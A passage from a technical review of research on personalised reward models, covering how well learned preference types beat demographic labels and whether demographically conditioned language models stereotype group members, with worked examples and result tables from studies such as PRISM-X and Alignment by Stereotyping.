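so four equally uncertain choices reduce it to a quarter. However, the encoder reads each choice separately. Four choices that contradict one another can therefore reduce the variance as much as four that agree. Contradictions show up only indirectly, by placing the person between several types and making their weights more even.

Another approach is to learn more from each choice. A record that Paul chose the short response doesn't show whether he strongly preferred it or barely noticed a difference. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, propose also recording how long people take to choose, because a quick choice tends to indicate a strong preference. They proved that a model given only a new person's choices can make wrong predictions even with unlimited data, and that adding response times solves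 this. But the proof covers only a single-layer transformer with a simplified form of attention. If people follow the Bradley–Terry formula, logistic regression on enough varied choices would recover their weights without response times. Response times may therefore help mainly by reducing the number of choices needed to learn a person's type.

#### How many types are there?

Developers also have to decide how many types, or clusters, to use. Park and colleagues proved that adding clusters involves a trade-off, because each person can be closer to the others in their cluster but each reward function has fewer choices to learn from. The reward functions average over real differences if there are too few clusters and fit noise if there are too many.

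*Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2025) groups people whose estimated preferences differ by less than a chosen threshold, so the number of clusters isn't fixed in advance. A strict threshold leaves little data to combine, while a loose one mixes people who want different things.

A common way to choose the number of types is to try several and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out choices. This number is useful for prediction, but it isn't a count of the types that exist in the population. With more choices per person, a model could tell apart people it had grouped together, and the best number would probably rise.

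#### Different types, identical predictions

Even unlimited data would not settle what the basis scores mean. Shenfeld and colleagues note that a program can transform the basis scores with any invertible matrix R and apply the reverse transformation to the weights:

V w_u = (V R⁻¹)(R w_u)

Every score stays the same, and so does every prediction. To see this, replace detail and directness in the necklace example with two new basis scores, their sum and their difference:

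| Response | Detail + directness | Detail − directness | Ines's score (weights 0.5 and 0.3) | Paul's score (weights 0.5 and −0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Short | 2 | −2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Ines and Paul have the same scores as before, but the description of their tastes has changed. Earlier, they cared about two qualities in different proportions. Now they agree completely about one quality and want opposite things from the other. No choice either could make would show which description is right.

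LoRe's rules for the weights exclude this version because one of Paul's weights is negative, but they don't remove the ambiguity. A model could use Ines's scores as one basis and Paul's as the other. Ines would then have weights of 1 and 0, making her a pure example of one type instead of an 80/20 mixture of two. The predictions for her, Paul and anyone whose tastes lie between theirs would not change.

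This matters if a developer wants to name the types, count how many people belong to each, or compare the types found in two datasets, because two training runs could make identical predictions but give different results for all three. A developer who only wants to predict choices can ignore the problem.

#### Preferences that the data never reveal

A model can fail to learn a preference because the responses in its training data are too similar, or because the people are. Park and colleagues' guarantees assume that the people in the training data differ along every dimension of preference in the model. If none of them cares whether a response mentions religion, the model can't learn a pattern for that preference. It will then represent a new user who does care with whatever mixture of the existing patterns fits best.

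Carefully chosen questions can fill gaps in a model's data about one person. Liu and colleagues' method looks for the dimension on which a user's record, combined with those of similar users, is least informative, and selects a question about that dimension. They proved that if the existing data are very unbalanced, the answer to one such question can be as useful as d ordinary answers, where d is the number of dimensions. But the method only works for dimensions the model already represents.

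### People of the same type can still differ

A preference type is also a group, but one defined by behaviour rather than by age, gender or country. As with demographic groups, preferences vary both between types and within them. Suppose two people each pick the concise response 80% of the time, but one makes an exception for medical questions and the other for recipes. A cluster model that puts them together gives them the same scores on every prompt, so it will be wrong about at least one of them on medical questions and on recipes.

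Prototypes, user vectors and low-rank weights reduce this problem, because people can lie anywhere between the types. But two people with the same weights still get the same predictions, and a model with five basis scores can describe people in only five respects. If Ines has a taste that none of the five captures, collecting more of her choices will make her estimated weights more precise, but the model still won't learn that taste.

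## Do learned types predict a person better than demographic labels do?

On most datasets, a person's past judgments predict their next one better than their demographic attributes do. But for chatbot responses, the advantage is at most a few percentage points, and a pooled reward model that uses no information about the user often predicts better than either. Past judgments help most when people disagree strongly and have given many judgments.

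### Describing a person's values in words

The methods in the previous section represent a person by a cluster or a list of numbers. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, use a written description instead:

1. A large language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads some of a person's ratings and describes the values that would explain them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language.
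2. A smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, reads this description and a new item, and gives a probability for each rating the person could choose.
3. The researchers train the smaller model on half of the raters and test it on the other half.

They repeated this, replacing the description with the person's past ratings, all their recorded demographics, or nothing. They trained a separate copy of the smaller model for each alternative, so that every kind of information had a model adapted to it.

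To compare them, they measured how much each kind of information reduced the loss on held-out ratings:

information = average loss without it − average loss with it

Suppose the model with no information always gives the person's actual rating a probability of 0.60, for a loss of 0.51. If demographics raise the probability to 0.62, the loss falls to 0.48, so demographics contain 0.03 units of information. If past ratings raise it to 0.70, the loss falls to 0.36, so past ratings contain 0.15 units. This measure increases when a model gives the right answer a higher probability, even if its best guess stays the same, so more information doesn't always mean more correct guesses.

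Four of the six datasets had more than 30,000 ratings each: political questions from OpinionQA, hate speech, the toxicity of chatbot conversations in DICES, and moral judgments (where the "raters" were values such as a right or a duty, not people). Past ratings were generally the most informative, followed by the descriptions, which kept over 70% of the information in the ratings they summarised. Demographics usually added little, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

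The exception was OpinionQA, where political affiliation predicted answers so well that the value descriptions had no advantage over demographics. Descriptions and demographics together generally gave the best predictions, so the demographic labels held some information that the descriptions missed.

#### Clusters of people with similar values

Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into two, four or eight clusters, each with one shared description. They started from 100 descriptions, looked for the few that together best predicted everyone's known ratings, and assigned each person to the one that fitted them best. They compared these clusters with the most predictive single demographic question in three datasets:

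| Dataset | Best demographic grouping | Value clusters that predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| DICES | Country | Two |
| Hate speech | Religiosity | Four |
| OpinionQA | Political ideology | Four |

Clustering can find demographic divisions where they matter and other divisions where they don't. In DICES, people in one of the two clusters tolerated offensive language, while people in the other were sensitive to possible harm. This division alone captured 60% of the information in people's past ratings. When the researchers used four clusters, each contained a similar mix of demographic groups. In OpinionQA, however, one cluster consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the method had no access to their politics.

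The comparison favours the clusters because placing a new person in one requires some of their ratings, while a demographic label requires them to answer only one question about themselves. It also doesn't show whether the clusters would predict better than several demographic attributes combined.

PRISM was the only one of the six datasets with choices between chatbot responses, and its results were too noisy for a firm ranking. Sorensen and colleagues used only the first turn of each conversation and compared the top-rated response with the runner-up. This left about 8,000 choices by 1,400 people, or fewer than six each on average. Still, the clusters included a plausible difference in taste between people who like simple answers and people who like nuanced, comprehensive ones.

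### A benchmark of contested choices

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on PRISM in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They built a benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, from the choices of 723 PRISM participants and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. They included only people with at least five preference pairs, and only prompts that GPT-4o mini rated as suitable for personalisation. They then removed the pairs on which five language-model judges all agreed.

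This removed many pairs in which one response was clearly better, which is probably one reason the accuracies are much lower than the 73% GPT-4 reached in the earlier test of PRISM profiles.

The researchers' own method, SynthesizeMe, prompts a language model to explain a user's past choices and keeps the explanations that help the model predict the user's other choices. The model then writes a persona from these explanations. SynthesizeMe also selects the user's most informative past choices as examples for the prompt.

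The table shows accuracy on PRISM, with 95% intervals, for three sizes of Llama model. The researchers only prompted the model in the first four rows and trained a model on preference data in the others. GPO is the small transformer that predicts a group's survey answers from a few examples, and here it treats each person as a group. VPL and PAL are the latent-variable and prototype methods from the previous section.

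| Method | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user information | 51.65% ± 1.25 | 52.80% ± 1.24 | 54.35% ± 1.24 |
| Demographics | 54.95% ± 1.24 | 54.06% ± 1.24 | 53.89% ± 1.24 |
| User's earlier choices | 51.70% ± 1.25 | 54.93% ± 1.24 | 57.76% ± 1.25 |
| Persona written from those choices | 51.12% ± 1.27 | 53.66% ± 1.24 | 53.84% ± 1.25 |
| GPO | 55.26% ± 1.25 | 56.48% ± 1.24 | 55.65% ± 1.24 |
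| VPL | 58.26% ± 1.75 | 58.23% ± 1.75 | Not tested |
| PAL | 56.81% ± 1.75 | 54.23% ± 1.73 | Not tested |
| Pooled reward model | 61.66% ± 1.70 | 64.29% ± 1.73 | 63.50% ± 1.73 |
| Pooled reward model with personas | 61.53% ± 1.75 | 63.11% ± 1.70 | 64.03% ± 1.70 |

The user's earlier choices improved the largest model's predictions by 3.4 percentage points over no information and 3.9 over demographics, which didn't help. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

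The smallest model showed the opposite result. Demographics raised its accuracy by 3.3 points, while earlier choices made no difference, perhaps because the model was too weak to find a pattern in them. But the demographic prompt came from an earlier study, so some of the gain may be due to the prompt's wording.

VPL was about 4 points more accurate than the demographic prompt with the 8-billion-parameter model, while PAL was about as accurate as that prompt. These comparisons don't isolate the value of personal information, because VPL and PAL were also trained on other PRISM participants' preferences and the models given demographics were not.

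The pooled reward model shows roughly how much that training can achieve on its own. It scored responses the same way for every user, yet it beat every method that learns types. Adding personas changed its accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.5 points, and none of these changes exceeded the margin of error.

The pooled model had an advantage because Ryan and colleagues trained it on the full datasets, not just the filtered pairs. It is therefore unclear how VPL would compare with a pooled model trained on the same choices. Their results still show that a developer with this data would gain more from ordinary training than from any of the personalised methods tested.

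Past choices may become more useful as they accumulate. On Chatbot Arena, which has no demographic data, past choices raised the largest model's accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0%. When the researchers varied the number of past choices from 2 to 15, each additional choice added about 0.8 points. The pooled reward model was still much more accurate, at 71.5%.

### How much does personal information add to a pooled model?

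The fairest way to compare kinds of personal information is to add each one to the same pooled model. Chen and colleagues did this in their study of what PRISM participants say they want and what they reward. Their pooled model, based on features such as length and formatting, ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly. Adding information about the person had these effects:

| Added information | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
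|---|---|---|
| Demographics and experience with chatbots | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Stated priorities, linked to features of the text | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Stated priorities, linked to how others perceived each chatbot | +0.02 | −0.11 to +0.17 |
| Preference for responses from particular chatbots | +0.13 | −0.04 to +0.30 |
| Requests in feedback on other conversations | +0.13 | +0.02 to +0.24 |

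Demographics made the predictions slightly worse, probably because the model learned patterns from its training participants that did not hold for other people. Predictions using the best personal information scored about 0.7 points higher than those using demographics, mostly because demographics had made the predictions worse.

#### Do people reward what they say they want?

The stated priorities came from the PRISM survey, in which participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. If these ratings describe real tastes, participants who rated creativity as more important should give creative responses a larger bonus.

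Chen and colleagues first measured each quality with software, for example by using the variety of words in a response as a sign of creativity. They found no clear evidence that people favoured chatbots with the qualities they prioritised. But when they used other participants' opinions instead, people who ranked creativity highly tended to favour chatbots that others had found creative. The priorities therefore have some connection to behaviour, but as the table shows, it was too weak to improve predictions.

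Real differences in taste can also be impossible to use. Participants preferred longer responses on average, with a mean effect of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these tastes follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses, other things being equal.

But a typical PRISM participant had only six conversations. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated their tastes from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of just 0.02. When they simulated people with stable tastes of the strength they had estimated, the correlations were still no more than 0.044. With tastes twice as strong, they were at most 0.133. We would therefore expect attempts to predict choices from PRISM histories to fail even if people's tastes are stable.

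#### Personal rating habits

Some personal information helps predict how a person will rate responses but not which one they will choose. Suppose Paul rates two responses 40 and 60, and Ines rates them 60 and 80. Both prefer the second response, but a model that predicts the same ratings for Paul and Ines will be wrong about at least one of them.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) corrects for this by estimating two numbers for each PRISM participant: how high their ratings generally are, and how much their ratings change with the reward model's score. If a person has given few ratings, the method pulls these numbers towards the average. The typical error in predicted ratings fell by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points. The share of pairs ordered correctly stayed at 68.3%, because raising or stretching all of someone's scores doesn't change which response comes first.

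Demographics could not replace this correction. Of the six attributes Raj tested, only gender had a statistically significant relationship with either number, and it explained just 1.8% of the variation in how high people's ratings were. A method with a lower rating error may only have learned how someone uses the scale, so the lower error is weak evidence that it has learned their tastes.

#### Asking the same people two years later

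Accuracy on old choices doesn't show whether people would like the resulting chatbot. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited PRISM participants back about two years later, and 530 of them talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary Llama model
- a Llama model whose prompt contained either the participant's demographics or a summary of their preferences
- a model trained on the PRISM choices of all participants
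- a model trained on the same choices, with a learned vector for each person

When participants saw one response from each of the four models, they chose the individually trained model's response 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the ordinary model's 22.0%, and the prompted model's 17.7%.

After longer conversations, the individually trained model averaged 65 out of 100, compared with 59 for the preference summary and 52 for the demographic prompt. Little of its 13-point lead over the demographic prompt came from learning individual tastes, since it was only 1.5 points ahead of the pooled model. It was 5.8 points ahead of the ordinary model, and the rest of the lead, more than half, arose because the demographic prompt scored about 7 points below the ordinary model.

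The prompted models scored low partly because their responses were the shortest. After an adjustment for length, participants were no longer significantly less likely to choose those responses than the ordinary model's. The individually trained model kept its lead over the ordinary model after the same adjustment.

### Do chatbot datasets reveal individual preferences at all?

The strongest evidence against learned types comes from Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They started from the low-rank formula in the previous section and split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part:

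r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u)

As before, e(x,y) is the response's embedding and V turns it into a few basis scores. The weights w̄ are the same for everyone, and δ_u is user u's difference from them. Setting every δ_u to zero gives a pooled reward model, so the difference in accuracy between the two versions measures how much the personal part contributes.

They first applied this to 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 preference pairs each. The shared part was about 3 percentage points more accurate than the existing reward model they built on, which scored 64.0%. The personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, well within the variation between training runs.

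The researchers checked whether something was hiding a personal signal. Removing the penalty that keeps δ_u small made no difference, and neither did looking only at the 37 people with at least 250 pairs. For 60 people outside the training data, estimating a personal part from five pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 points compared with the shared part alone. With 50 pairs, accuracy was still 0.5 points lower.

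In both Community Alignment and PRISM, the scores fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than scores fitted to somebody else.

#### Could the method have missed real preferences?

Eldagla and colleagues tested this on data where they knew the preferences. They first created 60 simulated users with different tastes. Scores fitted to a user were 40 points more accurate for that user than scores fitted to another user.

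They then added an artificial signal to PRISM by changing the embeddings of real responses so that two groups of users had opposite preferences. With only 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. If PRISM participants belonged to two types with preferences this strongly opposed, the method would probably have found them.

The planted signals were strong, though. Even the weakest was half the size of the typical difference between the embeddings of two responses. Real preferences may be much weaker, like the preference for longer responses that Chen and colleagues detected across participants but could not measure reliably for each person.

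Eldagla and colleagues also note that they used only two datasets and one base reward model. The personal part is linear, so it can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding. It would miss a taste that those numbers don't capture, or capture only in a more complicated way.

Too few choices could plausibly explain the PRISM result but not the Community Alignment result, since people had far more choices in Community Alignment. Similarity between candidate responses is also a less likely explanation for Community Alignment, because most of its comparisons used deliberately varied responses.

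#### An error in earlier results

The same work found an error in the code for LoRe, one of the low-rank methods described earlier. The code stored the response a person chose as ordinary text but the rejected response as a list, so the rejected response reached the model with extra brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the chosen response by its lack of these marks, without learning anything about preferences.

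With this error, held-out accuracy on PRISM was about 98%. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected it, accuracy fell to about 59%, the same as the reward model LoRe builds on. They report, citing private correspondence with the LoRe team, that the error had affected the published accuracies.

A score of 98% was also implausible in itself, because Bose and colleagues had few choices per person to learn from, and people don't always choose consistently, even when their preferences are strong.

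On Community Alignment, the corrected version of LoRe predicted 99.5% of the choices in its training data but only 61% of new ones, about 3 points worse than the reward model it started from. This gap is typical of overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. Eldagla and colleagues did better using the same low-rank formula with different constraints, so LoRe's result doesn't show that the formula is wrong. Claims that LoRe outperforms other methods on PRISM need new tests with the corrected code.

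### Where does personal information help more?

Personalisation can only help if people disagree. Dong and colleagues showed how much this matters by comparing eight methods on three datasets. Two of the datasets have simulated users, and the third, TL;DR, contains human choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% of users disagreed with the majority | How often the majority's choice matched each user's |
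|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6, simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | 8, simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | 5, human | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

On all three datasets, the most accurate method trained one shared reward model together with a vector for each user. Training a separate model for each user came second. Personalisation helped most on P-SOUPS, whose designers gave the users opposite tastes.

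On TL;DR, almost every method had about the same accuracy as a pooled model. The researchers picked the five people with the most annotations, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain this. The majority's choice matched each person's more than 80% of the time, which left little for a personalised model to improve.

Averages can hide large benefits for a few people. One simulated user in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A model trained on this user's own choices captured their preferences, but the pooled model did not. The comparison didn't include demographic labels, so it can't show whether one would have identified such a user.

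On the two simulated datasets, training on one user's choices also made reward models up to 20% worse at judging safety and reasoning. On TL;DR, where users differed less, these abilities remained largely stable.

#### Tastes in art and faces

Models can learn the individual tastes of real people when they have many judgments from each person. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, analysed ten public datasets of judgments about things such as faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. In the main art dataset, 553 people had rated a median of 479 works each. Predictions from a model with no personal information had a correlation of 0.43 with the actual ratings. A personalised model given 100 of a person's ratings reached 0.55, and 20 ratings were enough for about three quarters of this gain.

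The model represented each person by four numbers. These explained more than 80% of the variation in how much people preferred abstract to figurative art, but they contained no detectable information about age, sex or interest in art.

Ratings of attractiveness gave a similar result. The numbers predicted well whether a person gave higher ratings to male or female faces. But when Higashi used them to guess which of four groups a person belonged to, based on sex and sexual orientation, the guesses were right only 33% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

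People's tastes in art were spread along a continuous scale with a single peak rather than divided into separate types, and 28% of people were on the opposite side from the average person. In a case like this, a type is a convenient label for part of the scale.

How much personal taste affected the ratings also depended on who was rating. When 129 students in Japan and China rated some of the same artworks, personalisation improved predictions by only about a quarter as much. Personalisation that works well for one group may therefore not work as well for another, even for the same items.

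### What beats a demographic label?

For chatbot responses, the size of the advantage depends on what the personal information is added to:

| Data and measure | Demographics | Best personal information | No personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM benchmark, accuracy of a prompted 70-billion-parameter model | 53.9% | 57.8% | 54.4% |
| PRISM, accuracy of a pooled model of text features | 65.3% | 65.9% | 65.8% |
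| PRISM-X, average rating out of 100 | 52 | 65 | 64 |

In the last row, the model without personal information had learned from everyone's PRISM choices and scored almost as high as the individually trained model, so personal information explains very little of the 13-point gap. The first row shows the clearest advantage over demographics, but that model had no training on preference data. Once a model has learned what people generally like, a person's own history has so far added little on PRISM and nothing measurable on Community Alignment.

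Demographics are much harder to beat on political questions, because party and ideology already reveal much of what a person's earlier answers would. Past judgments have a clearer advantage in ratings of toxicity and hate speech. Orlikowski and colleagues likewise found that an annotator's ID improved predictions more than demographics did for annotators in the model's training data, but neither helped with new annotators. A method that learns from people's choices has the same problem with someone who hasn't made any choices yet.

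## Do models conditioned on a group stereotype its members?

When a developer knows only a new user's demographic attributes, a model has to guess the rest. Its guesses usually understate how much members of a group differ from one another, and often exaggerate the differences between groups. The effect on differences between groups is less predictable, because a model can also shrink or reverse a real difference, depending on the model, the question and the prompt.

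### Two separate errors

Flattening means showing less variety within a group than its real members have. Exaggeration means showing larger differences between groups than exist among real people. A model can make either error alone or both at once. Suppose four younger and four older people rate the importance of tradition from 1 to 10, and several models try to reproduce their answers:

| | Younger people | Older people | Gap between averages | Variance within each group | Variation explained by age |
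|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 7, 8 | 2 | 2.5 | 29% |
| Flattening only | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 2 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Exaggeration only | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 5, 6, 8, 9 | 4 | 2.5 | 62% |
| Both errors | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 6, 7, 7, 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 89% |
| Accurate average for everyone | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2 | 0 | 100% |

Either error raises the share of variation explained by age, so a high figure doesn't show which error a model has made. If a model gives everyone their age group's true average, age explains 100% of the variation, even though the gap between groups is exactly right. Telling the errors apart requires comparing the model with real people on both the spread within groups and the gap between them.

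### How close do profiles bring people to their group?

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested whether a demographic profile helps a model match a person's own values or only those typical of their group. They took 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey and had seven models answer 55 of its questions on behalf of each person, in three conditions:

- with no information about the person
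- with a profile listing age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status
- with an invented conversation about careers or investments, in which the user reveals similar details

Alignment here is the correlation between the model's answers and the person's own. Profiles raised average alignment in five of the seven models, consistent with the gains from steering on other surveys.

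To find out what happened to individuality, the researchers calculated the centre of each demographic group, which is the median of its members' real answers to each question. They then defined

homogenisation rate = share of people for whom the model's answers are closer to the group's centre than the person's own answers are

A randomly chosen member of the group would be closer to the group's centre than the person being modelled about half the time. A rate well above 50% for the model means that it portrays people as more typical of their group than they are.

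The last two columns of the table compare the answers of models given a profile with real people's answers. A value of 1 would indicate a match.

| Model | Alignment, no information | Alignment, profile | Homogenisation rate, profile | Homogenisation rate, conversation | Spread within groups | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 28% | 20% | 0.58 | 0.52 |
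| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 55% | 44% | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 69% | 47% | 0.49 | 1.40 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 67% | 52% | 1.04 | 1.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 80% | 40% | 0.57 | 1.40 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 81% | 32% | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 83% | 72% | 0.57 | 1.46 |

Qwen2.5 72B's simulated group members varied only 57% as much as real members, and the gaps between its groups were 46% too wide. GPT-5.1 reduced the variation within groups just as much but kept the gaps between them close to their real size. QwQ-32B preserved the variation within groups but made the gaps 77% too wide.

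A low homogenisation rate isn't necessarily good. Llama 3.1 8B scored 28%, so its answers were usually further from the group's centre than the person's own answers were. They also matched the person less well than the answers it gave without a profile, so the low rate probably reflects mistakes rather than attention to individuals.

#### Does the group label cause the pull?

A model that gave everybody middling answers would land near the centre of every group, because the centres are close together. Zhong and colleagues checked for this with a permutation test, in which they shuffled the group labels among the 1,000 people, recalculated the homogenisation rate, and repeated this 10,000 times. If the models' answers had nothing to do with a person's own group, the rate with the real labels would be similar to the rates with shuffled labels.

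For five of the seven models, the real rate was higher than at least 95% of the shuffled rates on all six attributes. The exceptions were the two smallest models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The five models' answers therefore leaned toward the person's own group in particular. However, the test doesn't measure how much of the rate the label explains. A real rate of 83% could pass even if the shuffled rates were typically 80%, provided they varied little.

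#### Does a conversation restore individuality?

Replacing the profile with a conversation lowered the homogenisation rate in all seven models, from an average of 66% to 44%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a short list of attributes prompts a model to recall a typical group member, and that the same facts have this effect less when they are spread over a conversation.

But answers can move away from the group's centre without moving towards the person. GPT-5.1's alignment was 0.54 after conversations about careers and 0.57 after those about investments, both below the 0.58 it reached with no information. The conversations contained no evidence of what the real person valued, because GPT-5 had written the user's side of each one from the demographic profile.

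The researchers repeated the comparison with 80 real conversations from PRISM. Three of the four models tested gave answers further from the group centres with these conversations than with a profile. This check again measured only distance from the centre, not whether the answers fitted the person better.

The effect also depended on the model and the length of the conversation. In a test with 200 people and conversations about careers, GPT-5.1's homogenisation rate was 85% after one turn, 81% after three and 24% after five. Qwen2.5 72B's rate was still 73% after five turns.

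### Is the group average simply the best guess?

One reply to these results is that a model that knows only a person's profile *should* answer near the centre of their group. If it always gave the group's true median, its homogenisation rate would be close to 100%, but hardly any other guess based on the same information would be closer to the members' real answers. On this view, a high rate reflects missing information rather than a stereotype.

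This is a good defence of a single guess about one person. It fails when the answers stand in for a population or become training data for another model, because they should then reproduce the variety within the group. It also assumes that the model knows the group's true average. If it did, the gaps between groups would be the right size, but they were too wide in five of Zhong and colleagues' seven models, though only slightly in one of those five.

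In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared two Claude models and two Llama models with an accurate group guess. The models predicted people's answers to the General Social Survey, which covers the United States, and the World Values Survey. The group guess was the most common answer among people with similar demographics, taken from a lookup table built from other respondents' real answers.

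On the US survey, the table was right 59% of the time and the models 50% to 59%. On the World Values Survey, the table was right about 39% of the time and the models 17% to 28%. The best models could therefore predict Americans' answers as well as an accurate guess based on their group, but none came close to that across 63 countries.

*Population Fidelity* (2026) compared the models with an even simpler baseline that ignored demographics and predicted the survey's overall average for every group. The baseline was at least as accurate as the models in 157 of 164 tests.

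#### How much do demographics explain in the models' answers?

Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in answers a demographic attribute explained, both for real people and for the models. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% for Americans and up to 67% for the models.

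These are extreme cases. Across all combinations of question and attribute, the typical excess was 3 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt and excluding one model's mostly unusable answers. The measure mixes flattening with exaggeration, as the example about tradition shows, so the researchers also compared the share of each group that chose answers at the high end of the scale. In the models' answers, the typical gap between the highest and lowest groups was 1.3 to 4.1 times its real size on the US survey and 2.0 to 4.7 times on the World Values Survey.

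Part of this may come from a difference in sample size. The human figures use the full surveys, while the models' figures use about 100 simulated people per question, and the averages of small groups differ by chance. If 100 people were split equally among seven political categories, politics would appear to explain about 6% of the variation even if it had no effect. Chance could therefore produce much of the typical excess, but not a figure of 60% or more.

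A model can also widen the gap between groups even if it estimates each group's answers correctly. In the 60/40 example, a model that always gives each group's more likely answer turns a gap of 20 percentage points into one of 100. To account for this, Chen and colleagues also asked the models for the probability of every answer. Demographics still explained too much of the variation, so picking the most likely answer isn't the whole explanation.

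#### Comparing models with an estimated average

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, tested the reply about group averages most directly. They described 14,000 Europeans to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, using each person's country, nine facts about their background and circumstances, and 21 personal values. The models answered 15 attitude questions as each person. A regression on these people's own answers estimated the average answer for each profile.

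Gemini's and GPT-5-mini's answers varied with the profile far more than the real answers did. If the variance of the real answers to a question is set to 1, the profiles explained 0.19 of it, so a model that always gave the accurate average for a profile would produce answers with a variance of about 0.19. The variance that depended on the profile was 0.62 in Gemini's answers and 0.47 in GPT-5-mini's.

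Demographics were not always to blame, however. Suchecki and Florès divided the explained variance among the three kinds of information:

| Information in the profile | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.037 |
| Background and circumstances | 0.059 | 0.221 | 0.081 |
| Personal values | 0.072 | 0.310 | 0.351 |

Country and background together accounted for 0.119 in real people's answers, 0.308 in Gemini's and 0.118 in GPT-5-mini's. Gemini gave these attributes more than twice their real weight, while GPT-5-mini gave them about the right total weight but relied too much on personal values that sounded relevant to the question. For example, belief in equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about reducing income differences, compared with 14% among real people.

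Even GPT-5-mini's answers were not accurate averages. Across people, they had a correlation of 0.55 with the estimated averages, and Gemini's had 0.59, whereas accurate averages would have a correlation of 1. The size of the error also varied by question. Gemini's answers showed twice the real differences between profiles in trust in others, but only about a quarter of the real differences in political interest.

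### When models shrink differences between groups

Some studies find that models make groups too similar. In *Necessary for What?* (2026), the differences between groups in the median model's answers were about a fifth of their real size in both surveys tested. On one question, Black and White respondents were 17 percentage points apart, but seven of the eleven models placed them within 5 points of each other even when the prompt stated their race.

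The form of the prompt may explain some of the conflict. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured how far each country's distribution of answers lay from the average over all countries. When the prompt gave four models only a simulated person's country, the countries diverged 1.8 to 5 times as much as they really do. Adding detailed personas reduced the divergence to between 14% and 59% of its real size.

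The traits of those personas came from the same list for every country, which would tend to make the countries alike. The measure is also sensitive to flattening. If a model gives nearly everyone in a country the same answer, the spreads of two countries' answers may hardly overlap even when their averages are close.

The same model can exaggerate differences on one attribute and understate them on another. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) reports that two models simulating viewers' reactions to videos produced an age difference that real viewers didn't show, and a smaller difference between men and women than real viewers showed.

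Models don't always understate the disagreement within a group. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that models asked directly for the spread of opinion in a group overstated the disagreement within ideological groups. The error was largest for liberals.

### Which groups does a label help?

An average over groups can hide harm to some of them. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate the offensiveness, politeness and intimacy of texts from three of the datasets that Orlikowski and colleagues had combined. They tested whether naming a demographic group in the prompt brought a model closer to that group. To measure this, they compared each model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with each group's real ratings, using the same kind of alignment score as OpinionQA.

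They tested 11 models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Before tuning, naming a group improved alignment with every group on average. After tuning, the overall effect was close to zero, because gains for some groups, including White people and men, cancelled losses for others, including Black people, Asian people and women. Alignment also improved for people with a high school education or a college degree but worsened for those with a graduate degree, so the education results didn't fit a simple division into majority and minority.

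Alignment fell most on offensiveness. Asking a tuned model to answer as a Black person lowered its alignment with Black annotators by 0.074, and asking it to answer as a Black woman lowered it by 0.087. On a five-point scale, a drop of 0.074 is equivalent to moving about 30% of the ratings one step in the wrong direction.

To see why, Occhipinti and colleagues compared the change in a model's average rating with the group's real difference from all annotators. Ratings here run from 0 to 1, and an accurate model would show the same number in every column:

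| Judgment and group | Real difference | Change before instruction tuning | Change after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
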